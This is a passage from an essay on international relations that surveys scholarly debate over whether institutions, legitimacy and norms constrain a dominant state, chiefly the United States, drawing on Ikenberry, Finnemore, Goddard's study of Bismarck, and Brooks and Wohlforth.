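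The United States did not offer the bargain to everyone. In *A World of Our Making*, an essay for the journal Democracy, Ikenberry writes that as the American order moved outward from the West into Asia, Latin America and the developing world, "more traditional imperial and great-power domination" replaced its liberal logic. This is roughly what we would expect from the worked example if the United States needed willing cooperation from Western Europe but could get what it wanted from Guatemala without it. The same democracy, with the same open politics, restrained itself in some places and not in others, which suggests that a democratic constitution at home does not by itself make a state restrained abroad.

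### Protection in return for compliance

David Lake, another American political scientist, developed a related theory in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). He argues that many states are not fully independent of each other, even if the law treats them as such, because some have accepted another's authority. The dominant state provides security and order. In return, subordinate states obey it in certain areas and accept its right to give orders there, so long as it keeps providing what they want and does not abuse its position.

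Ikenberry and Lake both describe an exchange, but they differ on where legitimacy comes from. Ikenberry argues that rules and institutions make a powerful state acceptable, while Lake argues that authority comes from the relationship itself and can exist with hardly any formal institutions. A small country that relies on American protection may accept American leadership without having a vote on anything. Restraint still matters, because subordinates will not give authority to a state that might use it against them.

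Lake tried to measure this authority with indicators such as the number of American troops in a country and whether the country had allies outside the American network. Countries that ranked as more subordinate spent less of their income on defence and were more likely to join wars alongside the United States. The United States was also more likely to come to their aid in a crisis. This fits a bargain in which these countries trade some freedom for protection.

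This evidence also fits other explanations. A country may spend little on defence because it is free riding, or join a war because it is afraid to refuse. American troops may be there to protect a government from its neighbours or from its own citizens. Lake's theory is most useful for explaining why a dominant state would protect people it could simply threaten. By protecting them, it gains compliance that it doesn't have to supervise. But the bargain works only if subordinates have something to give and want protection from some danger. If the dominant state is the main danger, the arrangement is closer to extortion.

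### Can institutions bind the state that made them?

The realist Randall Schweller reviewed Ikenberry's book in *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001). He called it a "hugely successful first step" but doubted that bodies like NATO could limit a hegemon. His central argument was that an institution that is the instrument of a strong state can bind weaker states but not the strong one, while an institution independent of strong states has no means of binding them. Henry Nau, a political scientist who thought both Schweller and Ikenberry neglected the role of shared political values, quotes this argument in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller.

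Schweller explained differently why no coalition formed against the United States after the Cold War. He argued that the other industrial democracies shared its values and did not fear it, because it had little history of conquest. He thought Western institutions had lasted because these countries were at peace, and had not caused that peace. Nau replied that this was a strange argument from a realist who also says that great powers expand when they can. Schweller answered that the United States had expanded, by enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans. To him, this did not look like the record of a hegemon bound by rules.

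Schweller is right that an international institution has no power of its own over a hegemon, and his argument is convincing if binding a state means physically stopping it. But few limits on powerful people work that way. A supreme court has no army, yet governments that have one usually obey its rulings, partly because officials, soldiers and voters might turn against a government that didn't. An international institution could bind a dominant state in the same way if the state depends on people who would object to a breach. How much it constrains the state depends on how many of those people there are and how much they care.

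Robert Jervis, in the same exchange, agreed with Schweller that no institution will stop a major power whose leaders have decided that their interests require breaking the rules. But he thought Schweller had overlooked how institutions can change what leaders want, and which tools they have, before they reach that decision. For example, the British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the world wars, so their leaders had little reason to use them in the Second World War. Jervis also thinks that Germany has no nuclear weapons today largely because NATO met many of West Germany's needs for security and status.

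His most interesting evidence comes from a Soviet Politburo meeting on 10 December 1981, where the leaders discussed whether to send troops into Poland. Mikhail Suslov, the party's chief ideologue, argued against it, saying that the Soviet Union had done so much for peace that it could not now change its position. Suslov said this in private to colleagues who had no need of propaganda, so it is better evidence than a speech. It is still not very strong, because the Soviet leaders had another way to get what they wanted, and three days later the Polish government imposed martial law itself.

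Jervis did not think this had much effect on the United States, which is powerful and insular enough to resist much of it. On the United States, he found Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry. Schweller objected that Jervis's argument was very hard to disprove, because any breach of the rules can be answered by saying there would have been more breaches without institutions. He proposed a test. If institutions gradually shape what states want, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. If they break the rules more often as it declines, the institutions were mostly reflecting its power.

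Ikenberry's answer changed after the invasion of Iraq. In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), he separates two versions of his earlier claim. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself so tightly to its institutions that it could not get out. In the weak version, a president could try to get out but wouldn't want to, and would suffer if he tried. Ikenberry says the Bush administration attempted what the strong version ruled out. He writes that it "may well have paid a price" and that it retreated from its policies in its last years.

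That is a cautious defence of the weak version, and a government that is losing a war might retreat from its policies whatever its allies think. Ikenberry's explanation of Bush's conduct is also hard to reconcile with *After Victory*. The book held that a larger gap in power makes restraint more attractive to the leading state, but he now counts the rise of unipolarity among the changes that created pressures and opportunities for Bush's conduct. It seems that a larger gap can also make restraint feel unnecessary, as realists would expect.

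In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry revisited his argument in light of the Iraq war, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. By then he had conceded that his first statements about why the order survived after 1989 were too strong. This grants much of Schweller's case, since it accepts that a determined government can pull a hegemon out of its own rules. Ikenberry can still claim that doing so is a damaging mistake, and showing that a state has broken the rules can't settle whether he is right.

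### The dispute since 2025

Trachtenberg (2025) argues in *The Rules-Based International Order* that this order never worked quite as Ikenberry says. He begins with the dismay over Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at a security conference in Munich in February 2025, when Europeans feared that the order was ending. Vance had said that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from values it had shared with the United States.

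The historian Marc Trachtenberg first disputes the idea that American leaders set out during the Second World War to build a liberal order. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China to police the world, while every other country, even France, would disarm. In 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister that the four could blockade a state that threatened the peace and then, if necessary, bomb it. These plans weaken the claim that the order was liberal by design, though Trachtenberg notes that Ikenberry knows about them. They matter less for whether the order's rules restrained the United States, because rules that nobody planned can still be binding.

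His argument about NATO matters more. He agrees with Ikenberry that the alliance reassured Europeans that the United States would not abandon them, since leaving a formal alliance of many countries is harder than dropping a promise to one. But he does not think it did much to limit American freedom of action. During the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1962, the United States planned with Britain and France what to do if the Soviet side cut off access to the city, but it was prepared to go ahead without them and had set up its own military command in Europe so that it could act alone.

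The Europeans did sometimes stop the Americans. In 1950 they resisted a plan for the rapid rearmament of West Germany, and the United States changed course even though it had threatened not to send combat troops. In 1954 the French refused to ratify a treaty for a European army that President Eisenhower badly wanted. Trachtenberg argues that they could do this because the United States needed the Europeans as a counterweight to Soviet power and couldn't simply give them orders. He thinks that when the Europeans deferred to the United States, they did so out of fear of what it might do if they refused, not because they accepted its leadership as legitimate. His main example is West Germany's acceptance in 1963 that it would not have nuclear weapons. Jervis had used the same outcome to show how well NATO met West Germany's needs.

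Both may be partly right about the Germans. But if Trachtenberg is right about the Americans, their restraint depended on having a rival, and the weaker allies had influence because the United States would have been worse off without them. That kind of restraint is closer to Diodotus's argument for keeping the Mytileneans alive to pay tribute than to a constitution. It would also help explain why the United States behaved differently in 2003, when the Soviet Union was gone.

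Defenders of the order now have to explain why the United States, which leads it, seems to be losing interest in it. Gideon Rose, in *After Hegemony*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, credits the postwar strategy with unprecedented peace among the great powers. He also says that large parts of the American public see few gains from it, after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the financial crisis of 2008 and years of stagnant wages. The worked example leaves this problem out because it treats a state's patience as fixed. The Americans who made the bargain in the 1940s remembered two world wars, and most of the voters who now have to keep it don't. These voters may value the future as much as their grandparents did but not believe that restraint will secure it.

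Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, finds that major powers are defecting from global institutions while much of the system carries on, supported by continued economic integration. He expects any restored or new order to come from middle powers, regional bodies, and networks of officials and private groups. If they succeed, Ikenberry will have been right that institutions can outlast the commitment of the state that built them, but those institutions will not have bound that state. Schweller's test is harder to apply because it assumes a leader in decline. When the American government captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, it broke with its allies' expectations while it could still defeat almost anyone, and it may have done so because it thought its allies could take nothing away from it.

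## How could other states' beliefs limit a power no one can match?

Constructivists would say that such allies still have something a dominant state wants, their acceptance of its lead. Finnemore makes this argument about a unipole, where it should be weakest because no other state has the power to stop one. She notes that the United States often failed to get its way after the Cold War. She grants that much of this came from bad luck, domestic politics and leaders' poor choices, but thinks some of it came from being a unipole.

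Finnemore's argument depends on what the unipole wants. She points out that a Nazi or Soviet unipole would have built a very different world from the American one, because it would have used the same advantage for other purposes. A state that wants only its neighbours' land needs little from the people on it, but one that wants other countries to open their markets and give up nuclear weapons needs foreign officials to act for it every day, mostly when it isn't watching. She describes three ways this need limits a unipole.

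### Asking for acceptance

A dominant state wants other states to cooperate, but forcing each of them would take too many resources, so it gives them reasons to cooperate. Those states decide whether the reasons are good enough. When it seeks their acceptance, it gives them some of its power, because "legitimation lies in the hands of others." Goodhart adds that a dominant state can choose how it tries to build legitimacy, but not how much it gets.

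In December 2002 Spanish forces, at American request, boarded a vessel in the Arabian Sea and found North Korean Scud missiles bound for Yemen, which said it had bought them lawfully. The United States soon let the ship go, and the White House conceded that it had no authority under international law to seize the cargo. Owners register a large share of the world's merchant ships in Liberia and Panama. In 2004, as part of the Proliferation Security Initiative, the United States signed agreements with both countries that set terms for boarding suspect vessels under their flags. These two small countries could grant or refuse the permission to board that the world's strongest navy wanted.

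Belief in the rules may not fully explain why the United States returned the missiles, because it also wanted Yemen's help against al-Qaeda, which was reason enough. The agreements with Liberia and Panama are better evidence that the rules mattered, because neither country could have kept the American navy off its ships. But the United States also gains from a rule that keeps foreign navies off American ships, so it had a selfish reason to ask permission.

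### Institutions that outgrow their founder

A dominant state can make its power more acceptable by putting some of it into an institution, with rules that apply to everyone and officials who carry them out. According to Finnemore, this changes the power itself. Officials and judges have to follow the rules to keep their authority, and the rules sometimes lead them to decisions that the founding state dislikes.

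In March 2002 President Bush put tariffs on imported steel. Other countries complained to the World Trade Organization, which the United States had helped establish, and in November 2003 its appeal judges ruled against the tariffs. The European Union prepared to tax more than $2 billion of American goods in return. Bush lifted the tariffs in December, saying they had served their purpose.

Europe's threat was material, and it may have been what persuaded him. But the ruling made the threat easier to carry out, because it made European tariffs a penalty that the rules allowed and meant that American retaliation would be a second breach of the rules. Without the ruling, European tariffs would have started a trade war, and Washington could have responded with more tariffs of its own.

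Ikenberry expects a leading state to bind itself deliberately, as part of a bargain. Finnemore argues that it may end up more tightly bound than it intended. Such a state can still resist, as the United States later did when it blocked appointments of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization until too few were left to hear cases.

### Useful hypocrisy

A dominant state that justifies its power by appealing to principles gives others a standard to judge it by, and they can call it a hypocrite when it breaks those principles. Farrell (2013), *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)*, reproduces a *Foreign Affairs* article by Farrell and Finnemore on how the United States had managed this problem. For example, the United States campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons but tacitly accepted Israel's and made a civilian nuclear deal with India, which had built its own outside the non-proliferation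 treaty.

The two authors think that hypocrisy of this kind helped to keep the American-led order running. To seem legitimate, the order needed liberal principles, but American officials could not always live up to them. Pretending to do so let the United States keep the principles while making exceptions. The pretense also suited other governments, which benefited from what the United States provided, such as open trade, and worried that public criticism would make it drop the principles and openly pursue its own interests. They also feared retaliation, so allies mostly complained in private. China and Russia complained openly, but few people thought those two countries behaved any better.

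In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former analyst at the National Security Agency, leaked documents about American spying. Most experts and the Chinese government already assumed that the United States was hacking Chinese computers, but China had avoided saying so. Farrell and Finnemore argue that the leak forced China to respond, because silence would have looked weak. They predicted a "hypocrisy collapse", in which the United States would have to either promote its principles less or follow them more closely. They also thought that the United States had been forced to stop shaming China over hacking, and that few would accept its distinction between stealing commercial secrets and spying for security.

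This prediction was too strong. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In September 2015 China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed with President Obama that neither government would support hacking to steal commercial secrets. The United States had wanted China to accept this distinction between commercial theft and other spying. The leaks embarrassed the United States, but a strong state can apparently survive a good deal of exposure.

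A dominant state can also stop pretending to act on principle. In essays from 2017 and 2018, Farrell and Finnemore argued that President Trump was not a hypocrite, and that this was bad for the international order. Allies can hold a hypocrite to the principles he professes, but they have much less to appeal to when a president says, as Trump did in January 2026, that only his own morality limits him.

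In 2009, *unipolarity is what states make of it*, a Good Authority blog post about Finnemore's article, said that the United States had suffered for pretending these social constraints did not exist. The post said that an American administration was unlikely to return soon to the idea that a unipole was free of restraint. If the American government learned this lesson from Iraq, it did not remember it for long.

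### Resources, results and the role of leader

The constructivist Christian Reus-Smit tries to explain why a state with unrivalled resources can have such trouble getting results. In *American Power and World Order* (2004), he describes this as the central problem of American foreign policy after the Cold War. In *International Crises of Legitimacy* (2007), he blames the habit of treating resources, such as soldiers and money, as if they were power. Power is the ability to turn resources into the outcome one wants, and legitimacy helps make this possible.

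Like Brooks and Wohlforth, he thinks a leader without legitimacy has to buy or force support, and he adds that such support is unreliable. Threats stop working when the balance of force shifts, people who take bribes expect to be paid again, and people who comply out of self-interest may stop when their interests change.

Leaders need legitimacy among the people whose help they want. A small-town mayor needs it in the town, but the Bush administration had global ambitions, so it needed legitimacy abroad as well as at home. Approval from American voters could not replace approval from the governments whose help it wanted.

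The gap between resources and results has other possible causes, though. Governments sometimes attempt things that would be hard even with full approval, such as remaking another country's politics, and weaker opponents may be willing to suffer more. If we define power as getting results, every failure will look like a loss of power, and we still won't know whether a lack of legitimacy caused it.

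The British scholar Ian Clark distinguishes primacy, a lead in resources that a state can have on its own, from hegemony, a status that other states grant. In *Hegemony in International Society* (2011), he treats hegemony as a role in which other states recognise a leader's right to do things that they may not do, and in return expect it to carry burdens that they don't. Several states can share the role, and Clark's examples include the great powers that managed Europe together after 1815.

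Clark and Ikenberry both think a leader needs other states' consent, but Ikenberry looks mainly at the leader's choices, such as how it designs an order, limits itself, and wins acceptance by offering good terms. In Clark's account, the other states decide what the leader's role includes, and they can refuse that role to a state that has restrained itself or grant it to one that hardly has.

On Clark's view, then, the United States could have had more primacy and less hegemony after 1991. Reich and Lebow go further in *Influence and Hegemony* (2017), calling American hegemony a fiction that realists and liberals have maintained and saying that if it ever existed, it ended soon after the Second World War.

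### When a norm changes what a state wants

All this assumes that a dominant state cares about others' beliefs because it needs something from them. But a state can also internalise a norm, which changes what the state wants. Hurd points out that such a state still pursues its interests, but looks for ways to do so within the norm. It follows the norm out of habit, and breaking it takes special thought and feels wrong.

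Suppose that a state would gain 10 units by seizing a foreign port, but sees an even chance of being punished with a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.5 × 30 = 15, so it leaves the port alone. If it becomes so strong that it would lose only 12 units when punished, the expected loss falls to 6, and a calculating state takes the port. A state that has internalised the rule against conquest no longer wants other people's ports, so it does not count the port as a gain, however strong it becomes.

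Finnemore's *The Purpose of Intervention* (2003) gives the example of strong states sending warships to collect debts from weak ones. In the winter of 1902 to 1903, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports, partly over money it owed. Governments agreed in 1907 to limit the practice, and it died out. When Argentina stopped paying its creditors in 2001, some American investment funds spent more than a decade suing it, and the American government did not treat a blockade as an option.

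A realist could say that courts and credit markets now put pressure on debtors more cheaply than warships did. That is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fully explain why officials stopped discussing the use of warships, especially when the debtor was weak and the sums were large.

### How Prussia justified an invasion

In *When Right Makes Might*, Goddard (2018) studies how a rising state's justifications for its expansion affect other great powers, which have to decide whether to accept or oppose it. These powers cannot see its intentions, and its actions are often ambiguous, since an invasion can be defensive. Goddard argues that they therefore pay close attention to the reasons it gives.

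She says these reasons work best if the rising state can speak to several audiences in terms that each accepts, and if the listeners worry that rules they depend on may not survive. A good justification can reassure listeners that the state's aims are limited, appeal to an identity they share, or leave opponents unable to object without contradicting themselves.

Her most striking case is the dispute over Schleswig and Holstein, two duchies under the Danish king. Prussia invaded them in 1848 in the name of the German nation, but pressure from Britain and Russia forced it to withdraw. The Treaty of London of 1852 confirmed the old arrangement. In November 1863 Denmark adopted a constitution that changed how it ruled the duchies. The Danish king died the same month, and German nationalists backed a German duke's claim to the duchies.

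Prussia was still fairly weak for a great power, and its minister-president, Otto von Bismarck, expected the others to stop it unless it gave them a good reason not to. He could have appealed to the German nation, to the duke's rights or to the treaty. In public he always mentioned the treaty, presenting the invasion as a way to make Denmark keep its obligations. He asked the other German states to call their military action in Holstein an "execution" instead of an "occupation", because calling it an execution meant accepting the new Danish king's title. Goddard coded the justifications in 44 reports in the Times of London from November 1863 to February 1864. Just over half appealed to international law, and the rest to the duke's rights or the German nation.

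Austria feared nationalism, which threatened to break up its multinational empire, and had refused the smaller German states' request for help in the duchies. Yet it sent 23,000 soldiers to fight beside Prussia. Its ministers did not trust Bismarck, but most thought his treaty language would constrain him. When they discussed the alliance in January 1864, only one suggested that Prussia might not feel bound by it.

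Russia had readied its fleet to help Denmark in 1849, but this time it said it would not "send one soldier or spend one ruble" for either side. It blamed Denmark's new constitution for the crisis.

The British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had threatened to defend Denmark because Prussia was violating the treaty. Once Prussia claimed to be enforcing the treaty, opponents of intervention could use Palmerston's argument against him. The cabinet refused to send the navy, and by February he had to accept publicly that the Germans were respecting the treaty.

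Bismarck used a different argument on Napoleon III of France, who had declared the European treaties dead and championed the rights of nations. Bismarck argued that opposing Prussia would put Germans back under Danish rule. Napoleon explained that he could not do this while demanding that Austria give Venetia to Italy.

Denmark gave up both duchies in October 1864. Two years later Prussia used a quarrel over them to go to war with Austria, and by 1871 it had united Germany under its own rule. The justification had restrained the other powers much more than it restrained Prussia. Austria's ministers had come to respect treaties so thoroughly that they expected Bismarck to respect them too.

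### Could interests explain all of this?

The strongest objection to the constructivists is that material constraints and interests may explain what they attribute to beliefs. John Mearsheimer says that nobody stopped Prussia in 1864 because the stakes were small. Russia was also weaker after losing the Crimean War, and it had reason to be grateful to Prussia. Prussia had offered help against a Polish revolt in 1863, while Britain and France sided with the Poles. Britain had a small army and would have needed an ally on the continent. Perhaps Bismarck's arguments gave governments a respectable excuse for doing what suited them.

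Goddard replies that the other powers saw that the duchies could be a first step towards a united Germany, so they did not think the stakes were small. Russia still believed that it could contain Prussia. Britain's government had also been divided in 1848, but had acted anyway. In her account, interests still mattered. A strong Germany could have been a useful ally or a serious danger to each power, depending on what kind of state Prussia turned out to be, and they judged this partly by the reasons Prussia gave.

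This explanation is convincing for Britain and Austria, where ministers argued about the treaty and changed course. It is less convincing for Russia, whose circumstances had changed a good deal since 1848. Denmark's new constitution also gave Bismarck's complaint some basis in fact, so his success may not have been due only to rhetoric.

The objection applies well beyond Prussia, because realists can usually find a material cost behind a dominant state's restraint. Constructivists answer that many of these costs exist only because people think an act is wrong. For example, Europe's threatened tariffs on American goods depended partly on a ruling that governments accepted.

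Other limits, such as an army's need to bring food and fuel when it fights far from home, do not depend on what anyone thinks is right. The Prussian case suggests that others' judgments matter most when a government has conflicting interests. A government with one overriding aim, and enough strength to pursue it alone, would be much harder to persuade.

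## Can a dominant state rewrite the rules that are meant to bind it?

Bismarck divided his opponents in 1864 by claiming to enforce a treaty that they respected. A dominant state may not have to fit its plans to existing rules, because it may be able to change them. If it can do so easily, other states' beliefs about what is rightful won't limit it much, even if those beliefs are sincere. Brooks and Wohlforth test this idea in chapter six of *World Out of Balance*.

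The two authors had expected a different conclusion. Both thought the Bush administration's foreign policy was a mistake, and in 2003 they began a paper meant to show that liberal, institutionalist and constructivist theories had identified strong outside constraints on American power. They never finished it, because whenever they looked closely, either the theories did not predict such constraints or there was little evidence for them.

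### How strong is the constraint?

Brooks and Wohlforth define a constraint as something in the international system that forbids certain actions, makes them more costly or compels others. They ask whether a state's own conduct triggers a constraint, and how much the constraint limits what the state can do with its power. A constraint is weaker if it covers few policies, or if the state can change it or undo its effects.

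On Brooks and Wohlforth's scale, a structural constraint comes with a state's position, whatever the state does. Ian Clark's view of the United States is close to this, since he thinks international society expects some balance among its members and so a lone superpower faces suspicion from the start. A state can avoid a strongly conditional constraint by behaving well, but it must give up many things it would like to do. In their reading, most constructivists think legitimacy constrains the United States in this way. A weakly conditional constraint affects fewer actions, and a clever government can reduce the damage.

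They rate legitimacy as weakly conditional, the lowest of the three. But it still does better in their tests than balancing by other great powers or the fear of losing a general reputation for cooperation, which they conclude do not constrain American security policy at all.

### How the strongest states made law

Their main complaint is that constructivists study how legitimacy limits power but neglect how power shapes legitimacy. They rely here on *The Epochs of International Law* by Wilhelm Grewe, a German lawyer and diplomat. Grewe found that Spain, France and Britain each revised international law to suit themselves at the height of their power. Spain developed law that justified its conquests in the Americas. France, the strongest land power in Europe, introduced modern legal ideas about borders. Britain promoted rules on piracy, neutral shipping and colonies that suited a maritime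 empire.

These states used bribes and threats, and offered profitable cooperation to governments that accepted their rules. They also decided which problems the law should address, so even rules proposed by weaker states tended to deal with the leading state's concerns. They could often manage without any rule better than others could, which made it easier to replace an old rule with one they preferred. As an invented example, suppose an old rule is worth 3 to the dominant state and 3 to everyone else. With no rule, the dominant state gets 4 and the others lose 4. A new rule would give it 5 and them 1. The dominant state can credibly threaten to abandon the old rule, since it prefers 4 to 3, and the others will then accept the new rule because gaining 1 is better than losing 4.

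This explains how a strong state gets other states to accept a rule, but they accept it because the alternative is worse. In Hurd's terms, they comply out of fear or self-interest, and they may never come to think the rule is right, though later generations might if it lasts. Until then, the dominant state has compliance that it may have to keep enforcing, and calling this legitimacy is misleading.

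Britain's campaign against the slave trade, which Brooks and Wohlforth cite as a success, shows how much work rewriting the rules can take. In 1817 a British judge ruled in the case of the *Louis*, a French slave ship, that the navy had no right to search foreign vessels in peacetime without their government's consent. Britain had by far the world's strongest navy, but it spent decades collecting treaties that gave it this right. The United States did not sign one until 1862. In 1845, however, Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slavers without Brazil's agreement, and British ships later entered Brazilian ports to do so. Brazil passed an effective ban on the trade in 1850. Britain did change the law, but it sought the consent of states it did not want to fight and used force against one that could not resist.

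### Breaking a rule to make a new one

Brooks and Wohlforth also argue that a dominant state often loses little legitimacy when it breaks a rule. Other governments may forgive a breach that looks like a single exception, especially in an emergency. This is why some experienced American officials objected to the Bush administration's National Security Strategy of 2002, which made a general doctrine of preventive war, meaning an attack on a state before it becomes a threat. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, thought the international system could survive preventive force only if the United States used it rarely. He and others warned that any government could claim the same right.

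A breach can also be an attempt to make a new rule. No world legislature can amend international law, so states sometimes change it by acting differently and waiting to see who objects. If enough of them follow, the new practice becomes law. In September 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed beyond America's territorial waters. Brooks and Wohlforth call this a clear violation of international law. Other coastal states quickly made similar claims because they stood to gain too, and within about five years Truman's claim had become an accepted rule.

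But the United States could not control how other states used its precedent. In 1947 Chile and Peru claimed rights over the sea itself out to 200 nautical miles, far more than Truman had asserted. Washington objected, and for years Peru and Ecuador seized American tuna boats that fished in those waters. In 1976 Congress gave in to the trend and claimed a 200-mile fishing zone. The United States benefited from the final rule, but Chile and Peru, both much weaker, did as much to shape it.

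Some rules are harder to break than others. Brooks and Wohlforth draw on the legal scholar Thomas Franck, who thought governments were more likely to regard a rule as legitimate if it was clear about what it prohibited and consistent with other rules. Rules are also harder to break when states use them often. Nearly every state trades with others every day, so following trade rules becomes a habit. Wars are rare and each is different, so a government can usually argue that the last case doesn't apply. The 1991 war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait is one of the few in which most people could agree beforehand that force was lawful.

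If they are right, legitimacy constrains a dominant state least when it uses force, where it can do the most harm. The ban on genocide is an exception. Governments rarely have occasion to apply it, but they widely regard it as binding because it rests on older and very widespread moral beliefs. A dominant state would find it harder to argue away rules that are seen as binding because of what they forbid than technical rules about self-defence.

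### Making it look acceptable

A government that wants to change a rule can make the change easier by presenting the new rule as a small addition to accepted ones. American officials said that the Proliferation Security Initiative built on existing treaties. They also offered other countries the same rights. The boarding agreement with Liberia, for instance, looked equal because its terms applied equally to both countries' ships. In practice only the United States gained anything, since Liberia had no navy.

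The law professor Michael Byers thought the initiative deserved support despite its faults, partly because of what the United States might do instead. Those alternatives gave the United States the bargaining advantage that Grewe described. Byers's reasons had a good deal to do with American power, though that doesn't mean he was wrong to support the initiative.

The doctrine of preventive war offered other governments much less. Few expected to use such a right, and some feared becoming a target. The administration also hardly tried to persuade them. A French diplomat recalled that American officials used to come to Paris to discuss any new NATO doctrine, even when Washington had already made up its mind. This time, he said, his government learned of the doctrine by downloading the document from the White House website.

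A dominant state can also break a rule without trying to change it. Brooks and Wohlforth suggest that it can make up for this by providing something that others value, showing respect for other rules, or describing the breach as an emergency. Their best example is Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. NATO bombed Serbia from March to June 1999 to stop its forces' abuses there, without the Security Council's authorisation. Most governments and legal scholars doubted NATO officials' legal arguments, such as the claim that refugees threatened the peace of the region. The American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, argued instead that the alliance had the legitimacy to prevent a catastrophe. After Serbian forces withdrew, the Council authorised an international security presence in the province. The legal scholar Richard Falk, like many others, came to see the war as technically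 illegal but politically and morally legitimate.

Kosovo is good evidence that people will excuse a breach if they like the result, but Russia did not excuse it. Russia rushed about 200 paratroopers to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO troops arrived, and the two sides faced each other there until they agreed on a role for the Russians. When President Vladimir Putin announced his invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, one of the grievances he listed was that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Security Council's approval. He would probably have invaded anyway. Still, Kissinger's worry about precedents also applies to an exception that was never meant as a rule, and Ukraine has suffered far more from the Kosovo exception than the United States has.

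A dominant state should also choose rules that fit its other positions and make objectors look inconsistent. The United States failed to do this with the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. During the negotiations in the 1990s, American officials wanted the great powers to control which cases the court could hear. They said the United States needed this protection because it sent troops around the world for everyone's benefit. But the United States had long supported war crimes tribunals for other countries' citizens, and most governments refused to make an exception for Americans.

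### Did the rule-breaking do lasting damage?

If constructivists are right, the Bush administration's conduct should have weakened the order that the United States led, as other governments left its institutions or set up alternatives. Brooks and Wohlforth found little sign of this by 2007. The World Trade Organization had grown to 149 members. The World Bank's centre for settling disputes between investors and governments, which had considered 26 cases by 1991, registered more than 121 between 1998 and 2004. Foreigners' opinion of the United States had become much worse, but Brooks and Wohlforth cite a study edited by Peter Katzenstein and Robert Keohane in which earlier anti-American feeling had little connection to whether governments supported the Iraq war.

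The evidence from the International Criminal Court is mixed. The Bush administration persuaded more than 75 countries to promise not to hand Americans over to the court without U.S. consent. About 45 refused, and roughly half of those lost American military aid. In 2005 the United States chose not to veto a UN Security Council resolution that referred the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan, to the court. The court survived American opposition, but its European supporters couldn't get it fully accepted without the United States.

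This is a fair test of whether the order was collapsing, but constructivists, who had argued that established institutions change slowly, could reasonably say that six years is too short. Growing membership of the World Trade Organization is also weak evidence of respect for the United States, since countries join to gain access to each other's markets. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that their evidence can't rule out that a more law-abiding United States would have won much more cooperation. They also agree that hegemony without legitimacy would probably be "nasty, brutish, and short." So they think a dominant state can get away with breaking many rules, as long as enough people still accept its leadership.

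### If constraints are so weak, why has so little changed?

The American political scientist Jeffrey Legro found the book largely persuasive. But he asked why, if the United States faced few outside constraints and would benefit from remaking the world's institutions, it had done so little of this since 1991, and with so little success. In *The Ties that Bind the United States*, Legro (2009) suggests that there were more constraints than the book allowed for, six in all.

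Three of the objections come from Brooks and Wohlforth's own book. They admit that other states would balance against a United States that tried to conquer the world. Legro replies that a dominant state would meet resistance long before that if others distrusted it, and that an ambitious programme of reform could make them distrustful. Brooks and Wohlforth also say that other states oppose Washington because of their own interests, not because it is too powerful. That may be a good argument against balance-of-power theory, but the opposition still limits what Washington can do. Finally, if hegemons need the approval that comes with rules, the rules must have some integrity, so a hegemon can't rewrite them whenever it likes.

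Legro also suggests reasons why change is difficult. Replacing an institution takes a lot of resources. He thinks NATO survives because it already exists, even though it is not the best way to deal with threats outside Europe. Great reforms have usually followed great wars, when governments are exhausted and willing to try something new, and the years after 1991 offered no such opening, except perhaps after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Foreign criticism can also turn Americans against their own government's plans.

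Brooks and Wohlforth mostly blame bad policy. They think the Bush administration relied too much on military force and neglected diplomacy. Legro calls this explanation a residual category, meaning it covers whatever their theory leaves unexplained. He also says they should have shown how better tactics would have produced a different result. The same criticism applies to Legro, because he lists possible constraints without testing any of them.

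The United States also had little reason to replace many of the existing rules, because it had written them. The clearest case of rewriting since 1991 is the World Trade Organization, founded in 1995. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Washington got the organisation's stronger trade rules partly by violating the old ones, which pressured other governments to negotiate. But the new organisation could also rule against the United States, as it did over steel in 2003. Other countries got some protection from American threats in return, which looks more like Ikenberry's bargain than a dominant state dictating terms.

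### The freedom to say no

In 2011 the Cambridge Review of International Affairs published a symposium on the book. In *Introduction*, Simms (2011) recalls that people had talked of a Chinese and Russian alliance against the United States after Kosovo, and of a European one over Iraq, but little came of either. The contributors mostly accepted this but disagreed about what it meant.

Erik Voeten, a political scientist at Georgetown University, made probably the best criticism in Simms's symposium. He accepted that the United States faced no serious rival, but argued that the end of the Cold War had freed other states as well. In the early 1980s West Germany faced the Soviet Union, so its chancellor, Helmut Kohl, agreed to take new American missiles even though most Germans wanted to postpone them. In 2002 his successor Gerhard Schröder could campaign against the Iraq war without putting Germany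 in danger. Governments that depend less on American protection have less reason to accept American rules.

Voeten also saw a contradiction in the authors' advice. They wanted the United States to use its lead to redesign international institutions, but they also argued that institutions hardly constrain it. Weaker states have less reason to sign if they don't get the control over the strong state that Ikenberry's bargain offers them. The United States could still pay or threaten them, which works for a single vote, but Voeten doubted that this could secure lasting agreement on something like nuclear proliferation. Other states can also create institutions without the United States, as European governments did with the International Criminal Court and Asian governments did with the Chiang Mai Initiative, a fund that made them less dependent on the International Monetary Fund.

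Like Schweller, Charles Glaser of George Washington University thought that other states formed no coalition against the United States because they did not fear it. He added that if Europeans had feared it, they could have armed against it, since the European Union had a larger economy and the technology to compete, and defending a continent is much easier than attacking one from far away. Legro (2011), in *Sell Unipolarity?*, similarly argues that a dominant state's aims often explain more than its dominance does.

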